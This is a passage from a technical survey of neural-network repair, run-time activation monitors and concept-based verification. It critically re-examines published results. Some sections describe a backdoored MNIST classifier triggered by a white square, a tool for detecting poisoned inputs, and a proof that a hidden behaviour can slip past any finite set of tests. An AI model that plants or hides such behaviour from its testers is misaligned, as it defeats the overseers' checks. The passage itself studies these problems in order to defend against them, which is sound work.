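which should stay between 0 and 2. For the input (0.9, 0.9), it is 2.6. Both neurons are on there, and wherever both are on, y equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding p = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ turns this into 2.5x₁ − 0.5. Since x₁ lies between 0.2 and 1 in this region, the new output always stays between 0 and 2. (The correction printed in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, also fixes (0.9, 0.9), but it produces an output of −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), a corner of the same region.)

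To confine the correction p to the region, the method builds a small network g that outputs 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 outside. The patch is

> ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K)

where K is at least as large as p ever gets in size. Inside the region, g is 1 and the K terms cancel, which leaves ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) = p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the original output stands. In the narrow border between the two, the patch has a partial effect, but Fu and Li prove that if g falls steeply enough, no neighbouring region goes from correct to incorrect.

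The guarantee is strong, but each region is tiny. Repairing 100 misclassified MNIST test images raised accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 98.0% to 99.0%, a gain of exactly 100 images. Repairing 10, 20 and 50 images produced the same pattern. The patches did no measurable harm, but they apparently corrected no other test images. An NNrepair rule, by contrast, fits thousands of images but does not guarantee their class.

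Small regions are less of a problem when a network has few inputs. On a simplified aircraft network with three inputs, Fu and Li found 87 regions that violated a safety property and repaired all of them. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's method reduced it to 85.6%. Fu and Li's repair added an average of 66 parameters per region to a network of about 3,000 parameters.

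They also repaired a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters. Correcting its errors on 50 difficult photographs lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 83.1% to 81.3%. The patch started at the third-from-last hidden layer, so the calculation involved only a small part of the network. Images that are far apart as inputs can fall in the same region at that layer, so the repair no longer guarantees that distant images keep their output.

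### Current methods and the models they reach

More recent repair methods with guarantees often use bounds instead of listing activation regions. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) computes bounds on a network's output as a function of the new weights, then looks for a small weight change that keeps these bounds within the allowed range. Tao and Thakur used this method to make CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet image classifiers and BERT sentiment classifiers give stable answers around chosen inputs.

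Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use interval bounds to stop a network from treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute. They report that their repairs generalise to as much as 95.93% of the full datasets and 93.16% of the input space.

For transformers, the repair of inner layers is still at an early stage. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, report that earlier provable methods for transformers changed only the final classification layer, which has just two rows of weights in a two-class task. They instead repair the dense layer before it, a grid of 768 by 768 weights, in BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. (They list NNrepair among the methods with formal guarantees, although its developers disclaim them.)

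WARP approximates the effect of a weight change as linear. It solves for a small change that corrects the failing inputs and keeps a chosen set of other inputs correctly classified, then repeats the calculation from the new weights. The procedure succeeds only when the actual network classifies every failing input correctly by a set margin, so running the network confirms that part of the guarantee.

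The method corrected all the failing inputs in four experiments, with between 47 and 108 inputs in each. The sentences had been altered to mislead the models. These are the results on other inputs:

| Model and task | Altered text, before and after | Ordinary text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 22.3% → 69.0% | 98.2% → 91.4% |
| BERT, sentiment | 23.2% → 64.7% | 98.5% → 92.7% |
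| DistilBERT, whether one text implies another | 37.4% → 44.1% | 99.2% → 83.8% |
| BERT, whether one text implies another | 39.3% → 47.9% | 99.0% → 86.2% |

The sentiment repairs worked well on new altered text, but the other two gained less than 9 points and lost about 13 to 15 on ordinary text. Hsu and colleagues also prove that small disturbances to the activations entering the repaired layer cannot flip a repaired answer, but a user cannot tell from this proof which rewordings of a sentence are safe.

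Provable editing has also been applied to large language models, though for a different kind of requirement. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) tested a method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 that constrains the network's gradients. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to each input, and researchers use them to explain predictions. Constraining them does not by itself correct a wrong answer.

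Methods without such proofs can handle larger models more easily. *CrispEdit* (2026) edits language models with billions of parameters by restricting weight changes to directions that, based on a local approximation, should have little effect on the model's existing abilities. *DeepProv* (2025) is closer to NNrepair because it selects individual neurons to repair. On an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, its repairs raised accuracy on adversarial images by about 55% on average, often with little loss on clean images. The repairs worked best against the attack they were designed for and only partly against others.

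Results like these come from tests, which are especially weak evidence that a repair has removed an unwanted behaviour. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that no finite number of tests can certify the removal if the tester only observes outputs and chooses inputs by a fixed procedure. For any such set of tests, three extra neurons can produce an output that is zero at every tested input and rises to a narrow peak between two of them. In their demonstration, an edited network passed tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs, but a solver found that the behaviour survived in a band 0.0006 wide. They also found a few such cases among small networks they had trained normally.

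Uddin and colleagues used a solver to provide the missing proof for networks up to a small transformer. Their method requires a precise definition of the behaviour to be removed. A backdoor like the one in the NNrepair experiments is hard to define precisely, because the repaired network should label images with a white square correctly, and the digit classes have no formal definition.

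## Checking rules while the network runs

Unlike repair, run-time monitoring doesn't change the network's weights. If an input fails the monitor's check, the system using the network can reject the answer, ask a person or switch to a more cautious mode. Activation-based monitors have two main designs. In one, a program learns rules from the network's past successes and mistakes, and the monitor warns when a new input resembles the mistakes. In the other, the monitor stores the activation patterns of the training data and warns when a new input produces an unfamiliar one.

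### Voting on whether an answer is correct

Prophecy uses a network's correct and incorrect outputs to fit decision trees that predict correctness, one at each dense layer and one at the activation function that follows it (Gopinath et al., 2025). For each new input, every tree votes "correct" or "incorrect". The monitor outputs the answer with more votes, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

The monitor counts every vote equally. If three trees vote "correct" and one votes "incorrect", it outputs "correct", even if the rule behind the "incorrect" vote has far more support than the other three rules. A solver cannot prove rules about correctness, so only tests can show how often the monitor is right.

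The original version of Prophecy checked each new input against its rules one by one. The 2025 version can instead store the decision tree and follow a single path from the root to a leaf. Gopinath and colleagues timed both versions on diabetes records, MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs. Storing the tree cut inference time by 69.59% on average, with most of the benefit on the image models. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the monitor.

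The two versions can also give different answers. The list contains only rules from pure leaves, so an input that ends in an impure leaf satisfies no rule and gets no vote from that layer. A stored tree still votes for the more common label in that leaf.

### A comparison of three monitors

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well Prophecy detects errors and compared it with two other tools. Two of the paper's four authors, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, also develop Prophecy.

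The first rival method, SelfChecker, estimates how the activations of each class are distributed at each layer. For a new input, it finds the class that best fits the activations at each layer, and raises an alarm if that class differs from the network's prediction at most of the layers it relies on. The second, DeepInfer, works backwards from the output to derive conditions on the inputs under which the output should fall in an expected range. It then compares the number of violations with thresholds set on validation data.

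The tests used 29 small networks trained on tables of data about bank customers, credit risks, house prices and diabetes, and one CIFAR-10 image network with 2.9 million parameters. The image network misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 test images. Prophecy ran on both tables and images without changes, but SelfChecker had to be modified for the tables and DeepInfer for the images.

An alarm is a true positive (TP) if the network's answer is wrong and a false positive (FP) if it is right. Silence is a true negative (TN) if the answer is right and a false negative (FN) if it is wrong. "Uncertain" counts as an alarm. The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

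> MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 if the alarms match the errors perfectly, 0 if they are no better than chance and −1 if they are always wrong.

Pinconschi and colleagues reported average scores of 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy on tabular datasets. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker scored 0.69, DeepInfer 0.63 and Prophecy 0.06. The researchers suspected that Prophecy had too few misclassified training images to learn from. When they gave it a balanced set of correctly classified and misclassified images, its score rose to 0.50.

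These rankings are doubtful because some of the printed counts do not fit the networks. On CIFAR-10, the true positives and false negatives should add up to the 1,955 errors, but they add up to 1,860 for Prophecy and 4,401 for DeepInfer. Swapping the true and false positives makes both totals exactly 1,955, so the tables probably have these two columns the wrong way round. SelfChecker's CIFAR-10 counts are consistent as printed. With the swap, the results are:

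| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Alarms that were right | MCC as printed | MCC after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 63.6% | 2.6% | 85.7% | 0.69 | 0.69 (no swap needed) |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 72.8% | 18.8% | 48.5% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| DeepInfer | 76.3% | 48.9% | 27.5% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 9.5% | 1.1% | 67.1% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

On these figures, SelfChecker is the best monitor for this network. DeepInfer flags almost half of the correct answers, and its alarms are right 27.5% of the time, compared with 19.55% for alarms raised at random. Without balanced training data, Prophecy misses nine out of ten errors, and ties account for 176 of its 277 alarms. With balanced data, it catches more errors than SelfChecker but flags about seven times as many correct answers.

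On the twelve bank networks, the same correction lowers DeepInfer's scores from mostly around 0.6 to between −0.08 and 0.09, which is close to chance. Prophecy's scores range from 0.10 to 0.44 and are higher than DeepInfer's on all twelve. SelfChecker's counts are also wrong, because they imply 538 errors for each bank network, but the networks made between 189 and 538. The claim that DeepInfer performs best on average is therefore unreliable.

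SelfChecker needs a lot of time and memory to achieve its accuracy on images. For CIFAR-10, it took 32 minutes to prepare and more than 22 minutes to check the test images, and it used about 40 gigabytes of memory. Prophecy took two minutes to prepare and 26 seconds to check the images, and it used about 4 gigabytes.

The study covers only one image network and reports a single run of each tool. Prophecy's results varied between runs until the researchers fixed the random seed used to build its trees. The researchers left out the simplest monitor, which warns whenever the network gives its chosen class a low probability, because earlier research had found such scores unreliable. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much any of the three tools adds beyond what the network's own confidence scores provide.

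### Storing the patterns seen in training

Prophecy needs examples of errors, which are scarce for a good network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a monitor that needs only correctly classified training data:

1. Run the network on the training images and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, store the on/off patterns that these images produce at a layer near the output.
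3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is called the Hamming distance.
4. When a new image arrives, look up its pattern in the set for the class that the network predicts, and warn if the pattern is missing.

The monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions about neurons that merges identical branches. Checking a pattern takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. In practice, these diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class score.

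If γ is too large, the monitor can never warn. In the small network from the first section, the three class 1 inputs produce two patterns in layer one, "A on, B off" and "A on, B on". The input (−1, 0) turns both neurons off, so with γ at 0 the monitor would warn if the network assigned it to class 1. With γ at 1, the stored set includes all four possible patterns, so no input can trigger a warning. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise γ step by step on labelled validation images and look for a value at which warnings often coincide with errors.

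A warning proves that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had an activation pattern within the chosen distance of the current one, though the prediction may still be correct. Cheng and colleagues argue that this guarantee makes such monitors easier to certify than ones that rely on statistics, because real-world data often differs from test data.

They tested the monitor on a 40-neuron layer of an MNIST network with an error rate of 1.19%. For every 10,000 images, their percentages correspond to these numbers:

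| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (10.7%) | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (21.9%) | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (31.7%) | 16% |

A larger γ makes each warning more credible, but the monitor misses more errors. At a γ of 2, which Cheng and colleagues present as a good setting, it misses five out of six errors.

They also monitored stop signs in a network for German traffic signs. With γ at 3, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and 54.54% of these were misclassified. These percentages are much better, but they fit a set of only 240 images, in which case six of the monitor's eleven warnings were right. On the same assumption, increasing γ from 0 to 3 removed 66 of 71 false alarms, and the monitor still caught six of the eight errors it had caught before. A sample this small is weak evidence of how the monitor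 would do on other signs.

### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

The MNIST monitor with γ at 0 flags only about 7% of correct answers, but nearly nine out of ten of its warnings are false because the network rarely makes errors. The network misclassifies 119 of 10,000 images, and the monitor catches 82 of these errors. It also flags 684 of the 9,881 correct answers.

The table shows what would happen if the monitor still caught 69% of errors and flagged 7% of correct answers, but the network made more or fewer errors:

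| Error rate of the network | Errors caught per 10,000 images | False alarms per 10,000 images | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.55%, as for the CIFAR-10 network | 1,347 | 557 | 71% |
| 1.19%, as measured | 82 | 684 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 692 | 1% |

If a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, a smaller share of its alarms are correct when the network makes fewer errors. This partly explains SelfChecker's success on CIFAR-10, where the network got one answer in five wrong and 86% of the alarms were correct. With the same rates on a network that makes errors 1% of the time, only about 20% of the alarms would be correct.

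For half of its alarms on MNIST to be real errors, a monitor that still catches 82 errors could flag at most 82 correct answers, or 0.8% of them. How precise it needs to be depends on what an alarm triggers. An operator may be willing to look at nine images to find one error, but a car that brakes at every alarm would be dangerous if nine out of ten were false.

Frequent alarms can be useful even if each alarm is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues suggest that if patterns not seen in training become frequent, the data has probably changed since then and the network may need updating. Developers can notice this increase without knowing which answers are wrong.

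### Boxes of activation values

On/off patterns don't record how strongly each neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the range of values each neuron takes. It aims to detect kinds of objects that were absent from training, which a classifier would otherwise assign to one of the classes it was trained on.

For each class, the method collects the activations of the correctly classified training inputs at a late layer. It groups similar activations into clusters and draws the smallest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a new input only if its activations fall in one of the boxes of the predicted class.

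In their example, the monitored layer has two neurons. Training inputs of the first class give the values (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so that class's box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The second class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. If a new input produces (0.2, 0.3), which is outside both boxes, the monitor rejects it whichever class the network predicts. If an input produces (0.4, 0.48) but the network predicts the second class, the monitor also rejects it, because those values are in the first class's box.

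Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron, so this monitor can handle larger layers than a decision diagram can. It also works with any activation function, whereas on/off patterns suit ReLU. Other shapes can fit the data more tightly, but Henzinger and colleagues found the results unconvincing. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes after a preliminary study of alternatives, partly because they are efficient to build, store and check.

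A box can accept an unfamiliar object whose activations fall in the empty space inside it. For example, if a class has two separate groups of activations, one box around both also covers the gap between them. Clustering reduces this risk by giving each group its own box, but smaller boxes reject more inputs that belong to the class. Henzinger and colleagues suggest enlarging the boxes if the activations that cause false alarms fall just outside them, and collecting more training data if those activations fall far away.

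The boxes provide two guarantees. First, the monitor never rejects an input that was used to build them. Second, if the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them, every rejected input lies outside the predicted class. The second guarantee is hard to use because a finite dataset cannot show that the boxes have converged. An unusual but genuine future example could still fall outside the boxes. Neither guarantee ensures that an accepted answer is correct.

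### Ruling out alarms caused by small disturbances

Cheng later tried stored-pattern monitoring on a small laboratory race track, where a network used camera images to plot a vehicle's path. Slight changes in lighting set off false alarms, although the surroundings were familiar. Adding validation data to the stored set did not solve the problem.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) therefore accounts for small input changes when building the monitor. For each training input, the method computes a range covering the values each monitored neuron can take when every input value may change by up to Δ. Solvers use the same kind of bounds to find stable neurons. A box monitor then makes its box large enough to contain these ranges. An on/off monitor marks a neuron as on or off only if its whole range is on one side of the threshold, and otherwise allows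 both states.

Suppose a monitor for the small network has stored only the pattern for the input (1, −1), which is "A on, B off". With Δ at 0.1, A lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so it is always on, but the sum that B receives lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so B can be on or off. The robust monitor therefore stores "A on, B either". The input (1.05, −0.95) switches B on, so only the ordinary monitor would raise an alarm.

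The robust monitor is proven to raise no warning on any input within Δ of a training input. The method can also apply Δ to the values at an inner layer, and the guarantee then covers inputs whose values at that layer are similar to those of a training input. The proof covers only false alarms. Because the robust monitor accepts every input the ordinary one accepts, and more, it cannot catch a problem that the ordinary one misses.

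On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the robust monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one, but does not give the detection rates. Some other monitors had no false alarms because they hardly ever gave a warning. Even 0.125% may be too high for a vehicle. At 30 images a second, it means one false alarm every 27 seconds on average, compared with one every 5 seconds for the ordinary monitor, although alarms may come in bursts because consecutive images are similar.

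Cheng also extends the monitor to record which of several ranges a neuron's value falls in, much as threshold rules refine on/off patterns. With two bits per neuron, the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four ranges from lowest to highest. A survey, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), points out that the Hamming distance between codes then no longer reflects how far apart the ranges are. Moving up one range from 01 to 10 changes two bits, while moving up two ranges from 00 to 10 changes only one.

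The survey also describes a version for detecting unfamiliar inputs that does not use decision diagrams. This version counts the neurons that differ between two on/off patterns, which avoids the diagrams' limit on the number of neurons. According to the survey, the resulting detectors are state of the art.

The replicability study did not include monitors that use stored patterns or boxes, so it doesn't show whether they would outperform the monitors that learn from errors. The two designs also serve different purposes. Pinconschi and colleagues expect the tools they tested to work mainly on inputs similar to the training data, whereas a monitor like Henzinger's is meant to detect inputs that differ from that data.

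### Detecting poisoned inputs

A monitor can also look for backdoor attacks. Four of the five developers of NNrepair later built AntidoteRT, a tool that protects backdoored networks without changing their weights. According to Gopinath and colleagues, AntidoteRT runs the network on clean and poisoned samples and uses Prophecy to learn activation patterns from both. At run time, it uses these patterns to check whether a new input is likely to be poisoned and, if so, to guess the input's true label.

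The poisoned MNIST network from the previous section labels any image with a white square as a 7. If a 3 with a white square matches a pattern of the poisoned samples, the tool can reject the answer 7. If the image also matches a pattern typical of a clean 3, the tool can suggest 3 instead.

The second step works only if the square leaves enough of the digit's usual activations intact. If the trigger changes most of the monitored layer, the tool can still detect the attack but has little to base its guess on. The method also has to learn from poisoned samples, so someone must already have found examples of the attack. A different trigger might not produce the same patterns. Gopinath and colleagues summarise AntidoteRT without giving detection rates.

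### Answering early

A run-time check can also save time. The shortcuts described in the first section return a prediction as soon as an input matches a rule at an early layer. On MNIST, they cut running time by 22%, with some loss of accuracy.

That loss of accuracy follows from how Gopinath and colleagues chose the rules. Their 98% threshold allowed a rule to be wrong on up to 2% of the validation images it covered, which is more than three times the full network's error rate. A stricter threshold would preserve more of the accuracy, but fewer rules would qualify, so more images would pass through every layer.

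Proved rules would avoid this trade-off. If a solver has proved that a pattern always leads to a certain class, returning that class early gives the same answer as running the full network. The rules in this experiment had passed tests but had not been proved, and a proof would be difficult because most of the network came after the layer they used.

Early answers also conflict with the monitors described above, which usually check layers near the output. An input that gets an early answer never reaches those layers. A system that used both would need a separate check at the early layer, where the activations carry less information about the class.

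## Stating rules in human concepts with the help of a vision-language model

The conditions in an activation rule refer to numbered neurons, such as "neuron 31 is at most 4.32". A solver or monitor can check this condition, but an engineer cannot compare it with a requirement such as "steer only when the centre line is visible", because nobody knows what neuron 31 stands for. NAPs have the same weakness, so they need an outside standard.

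Feature-guided analysis ties rules to things people can see in an image, but people must first label examples of those things. Con-spec, a specification language, replaces those labels with captions, which CLIP turns into vectors. CLIP supplies only the vocabulary, and the model under study is a separate, smaller image classifier.

### Learning rules for visible features

A team that included Gopinath and Păsăreanu introduced feature-guided analysis in 2023. Like Prophecy, the method learns threshold rules, but it learns them from labels for whether an image shows a feature such as a shadow. As with rules about correctness, the evidence for these rules has to come from held-out images, not from a solver.

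The developers tried the method on two networks. TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position and angle relative to the centre line of a runway, and the developers labelled 450 of its images by hand. YOLOv4-Tiny detects objects in street photographs, and they used 4,000 images that already had annotations. In each case, half the images served to learn the rules and half to test them. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study, reprint the results, including these:

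| Network | Feature | Test precision | Test recall | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | centre line present | 93.0% | 100% | 4 |
| TaxiNet | centre line absent | 100% | 12.0% | 2 |
| TaxiNet | shadow present | 100% | 69.2% | 3 |
| TaxiNet | aircraft on the centre line | 13.5% | 45.5% | 6 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | vehicle present | 91% | 59% | 20 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | vehicle absent | 69% | 31% | 11 |
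| YOLOv4-Tiny | pedestrian present | 70% | 35% | 25 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | pedestrian absent | 77% | 22% | 14 |

The developers suggest using the centre-line rules as a run-time monitor that accepts images with a centre line and rejects images without one. The precision of 93% is less impressive because most of the images show a centre line. When the developers applied the rule to 2,000 images, 1,822 satisfied it. If its precision and recall were the same on these images, about 85% of them had a centre line, so accepting every image would give a precision of about 85%. The rule for a missing centre line found only 12% of the images without one, so a monitor that rejected only the images matching this rule would accept most images without a centre line.

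The base rates for the street photographs are unknown, but the rules clearly carry some information. If they carried none, the precisions of the "present" and "absent" rules would add up to 100%. They add up to 147% for pedestrians and 160% for vehicles.

Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments because TaxiNet is proprietary and the retrained object detector was not available. They wrote their own version of the method and applied it to MNIST and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. On MNIST, the best rule for each feature had an average test precision of 99.63% and an average recall of 60.30%. On the lymphoma images, the averages were 99.37% and 46.08%. They conclude that their results confirm the method's maturity.

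That conclusion is too strong, because the "features" in the replication were classes or combinations of classes. The feature "line", for example, covered every 1, 4 and 7, however the digit was drawn. The network was trained to tell the digits apart, whereas TaxiNet was not trained to report shadows. At least eight of the fourteen MNIST rules also appear to use the network's ten final class scores, so they largely restate its prediction. In the lymphoma data, only whole images had a diagnosis. The researchers cut them into small patches, labelled each patch with the output of an existing network and kept only the patches on which that network was at least 95% confident. High precision on these labels therefore shows agreement with that network rather than with a pathologist.

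In the replication, recall depended heavily on the network. It averaged 60%, 76% and 82% on three MNIST networks, and 46% and 84% on two lymphoma networks. When one lymphoma network was trained on five different splits of the data, average recall ranged from 67% to 90%, while precision hardly changed.

Formica and colleagues also learned rules for all 375 combinations of two to four digits. The best rule for "1 or 6" covered 94% of the relevant training images, and the best for "6 or 9" covered 88%, although a 6 looks more like a 9 than like a 1. They infer that the network's reasoning does not follow human reasoning. But when they retrained the same architecture for this experiment, recall for "2 or 7" rose from 75% to 93%, so the six-point gap may be due to chance variation in training.

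A simple way to raise recall is to accept any of several rules. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, illustrate this with an invented dataset in which 4,000 images have a feature and 3,203 do not:

- "Neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94" holds for 2,931 images, of which 2,900 have the feature.
- "Neuron 31 is above 4.32 and neuron 39 is at most 3.29" holds for 1,321 images, of which 1,100 have the feature.

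No image can satisfy both rules, because they require different values of neuron 31, so their recalls of 72.5% and 27.5% add up to 100%. The precision of the pair is 4,000 out of 4,252, or 94%. In the actual tests, combining the ten rules with the highest training recall for each feature raised average test recall by about 26 points on MNIST and 31 on lymphoma, while precision fell by less than one point.

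### Writing a requirement in Con-spec

Feature-guided analysis needs labelled images for every new feature. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by describing features in words. Con-spec, their language, has two kinds of basic statement. "predict(truck)" means that the classifier labels the image as a truck. "wheels > ears" means that the concept "wheels" is stronger in the image than the concept "ears". Users can join these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which is enough to write a requirement such as

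> predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

In words, whenever the classifier predicts a truck, its internal representation of the image should be closer to "wheels" than to "ears".

All statements about concepts in Con-spec compare one concept with another. Its shorthand for "the image contains wheels" means only that "wheels" is stronger than every other concept on a chosen list. An image with neither wheels nor ears can still satisfy "wheels > ears" if it is slightly closer to "wheels" than to "ears".

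Mangal and colleagues tested the language on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, such as truck, ship and cat. People had marked which of 18 attributes each photograph shows. The researchers counted an attribute as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the class's training images. For trucks, the relevant attributes are wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Pairing each of these six with each of the other twelve gives 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks, and the ten classes together have 522. The researchers used the attribute labels only to produce these comparisons, and they expect that in practice experts will write them directly.

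### How CLIP measures the strength of a concept

The classifier in the case study is ResNet18, a convolutional network that is 96.73% accurate on RIVAL-10. Its encoder turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and its head, a single linear layer, turns the embedding into ten class scores. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions. CLIP's embeddings also have 512 numbers, but they are not directly comparable with ResNet18's.

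Mangal and colleagues therefore learn a map from one set of embeddings to the other. If w is ResNet18's embedding of an image, the mapped embedding is

> z = M·w + d

where M is a grid of 512 by 512 numbers and d is a list of 512. Training chooses them to minimise the average squared distance between z and CLIP's own embedding of the same image, over 21,000 training images.

For each concept, CLIP's text encoder processes about 70 captions, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and the average of their embeddings becomes the concept's vector q. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine similarity between z and q:

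> strength = z·q / (‖z‖ ‖q‖)

where ‖z‖ and ‖q‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The value is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Turning the requirement into a query

To check "predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears", the solver looks for a counterexample, which is an embedding that the head labels as a truck but that is at least as close to "ears" as to "wheels". The query has four parts:

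1. Each of the 512 values of w lies in a given range, so w lies in a box.
2. The truck score computed from w is at least as high as each of the other nine scores.
3. z = M·w + d.
4. z·q(ears)/‖q(ears)‖ is greater than z·q(wheels)/‖q(wheels)‖.

The last condition omits the length of z because it would appear on both sides and cancel out. Since the head is a single linear layer, every condition is then linear, and the solver, SCIP, takes at most a few seconds per query. None of the conditions involve the convolutional layers. If the solver finds no counterexample, the requirement holds for every image whose embedding lies in the box.

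An invented example shows how the check works and how it can mislead. Suppose that each embedding has two values, w₁ and w₂, that the truck score is w₁ and the only other score is w₂, and that the map leaves embeddings unchanged. Let the vector for "wheels" be (1, 0) and the vector for "ears" be (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Two truck images have the embeddings (0.8, 0.1) and (1, 0.45). The dot products with "wheels" and "ears" are 0.8 and 0.56 for the first image, and 1 and 0.96 for the second. Both images meet the requirement.

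In the smallest box around them, w₁ ranges from 0.8 to 1 and w₂ from 0.1 to 0.45. The box contains the corner (0.8, 0.45), which the head also labels as a truck, but there "ears" is 0.84 and "wheels" is 0.8. The solver would report this corner as a counterexample, although there may be no image that produces it. With 512 values, a box has far more corners of this kind.

### What the solver found for ResNet18

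Mangal and colleagues attempted only comparisons that held for more than 95% of training images. They drew boxes around the embeddings of all images that ResNet18 assigns to a class, of those it assigns correctly, and of smaller groups. Each smaller group contained the images that satisfy one activation rule, found with the 2019 method of Gopinath and colleagues. The rules gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

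They asked the solver for a yes or no answer and also for the largest amount ε by which "ears" could exceed "wheels" in the fourth condition. An ε of zero means there is no violation. Since the condition leaves out the length of z, ε is not a difference between two cosine similarities and is useful mainly for comparing queries.

In the boxes around whole classes, the requirement "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding for trucks, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a high violation. Leaving out misclassified images reduced the violation for every requirement, and using boxes from activation rules generally reduced it further. Different boxes satisfied different requirements, so the network may represent some groups of trucks differently from others.

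Every requirement held in two truck boxes and one car box, but each of these boxes contained a single embedding, so the proofs show no more than running the network on one image would. Mangal and colleagues conclude that such properties hold only in small regions, much like the proofs about small changes to one picture. The experiment showed that a solver can handle questions about wheels and ears, but did not establish any such requirement for trucks or cars as a whole.

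Choosing comparisons that already held for 95% of the images also limits what the proofs can reveal. If the classifier breaks a requirement for one truck in ten, an engineer would want to know, but the solver never checks that requirement, so the problem shows up only in the statistics.

### How far to trust the map and CLIP

Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only with respect to the meaning that the map and CLIP give each concept. For example, if the vector for "wheels" represents roads, a valid proof about "wheels" establishes a property of how the model handles roads.

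On test images, the mapped embeddings differ from CLIP's own embeddings by a mean squared error of 0.963, and the coefficient of determination (R²) is 0.786. The map therefore reproduces about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, and the remaining 21% could matter in a close comparison between two concepts.

One test of CLIP's grasp of concepts measures how often the expected comparisons hold for test images of each class. With CLIP's own image embeddings, nearly all the comparisons for trucks hold at high rates, except those involving "text". The results are similar when the map is used. This is good evidence that the concept vectors reflect the differences between classes.

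It is weaker evidence that the vectors follow the concepts themselves. If the vector for "wheels" represented vehicles in general, it would still be stronger than the one for "ears" on almost every truck image. A stricter test would compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels. RIVAL-10's attribute labels would allow this, but the researchers validated the vectors only against the class labels.

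Even with a perfect vector for "wheels", a proof that the classifier meets the requirement would show only that the embedding contains information about wheels when the head predicts a truck. The head could still base its decision on a different part of the embedding, such as one that represents the road. So the proof would not establish Mangal and colleagues' claim that a classifier which meets these requirements predicts trucks for the "right" reasons.

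### Locating errors with semantic heatmaps

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use the same classifier, map and concepts for statistics instead of proofs. They first test whether an error comes from ResNet18's encoder or its head. They take an image that ResNet18 misclassifies but CLIP labels correctly by zero-shot classification, which chooses the class whose captions best match the image. They then replace CLIP's image embedding with the mapped ResNet18 embedding and run the zero-shot classifier again. If the label becomes wrong, they attribute the error to the encoder. If it stays correct, they attribute the error to the head, because the embedding apparently contained the right information.

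ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP labelled 145 of these correctly. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of the 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

A bad map could produce the same error as a bad encoder. Both papers include a picture of a ship that CLIP labels as a ship but ResNet18 labels as a frog. Its mapped embedding also comes out as a frog. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two models' embeddings are not perfectly aligned, whereas Hu and colleagues present it as an encoder error. Hu and colleagues' reading is more plausible here, because a map that failed at random would be unlikely to reproduce ResNet18's mistake.

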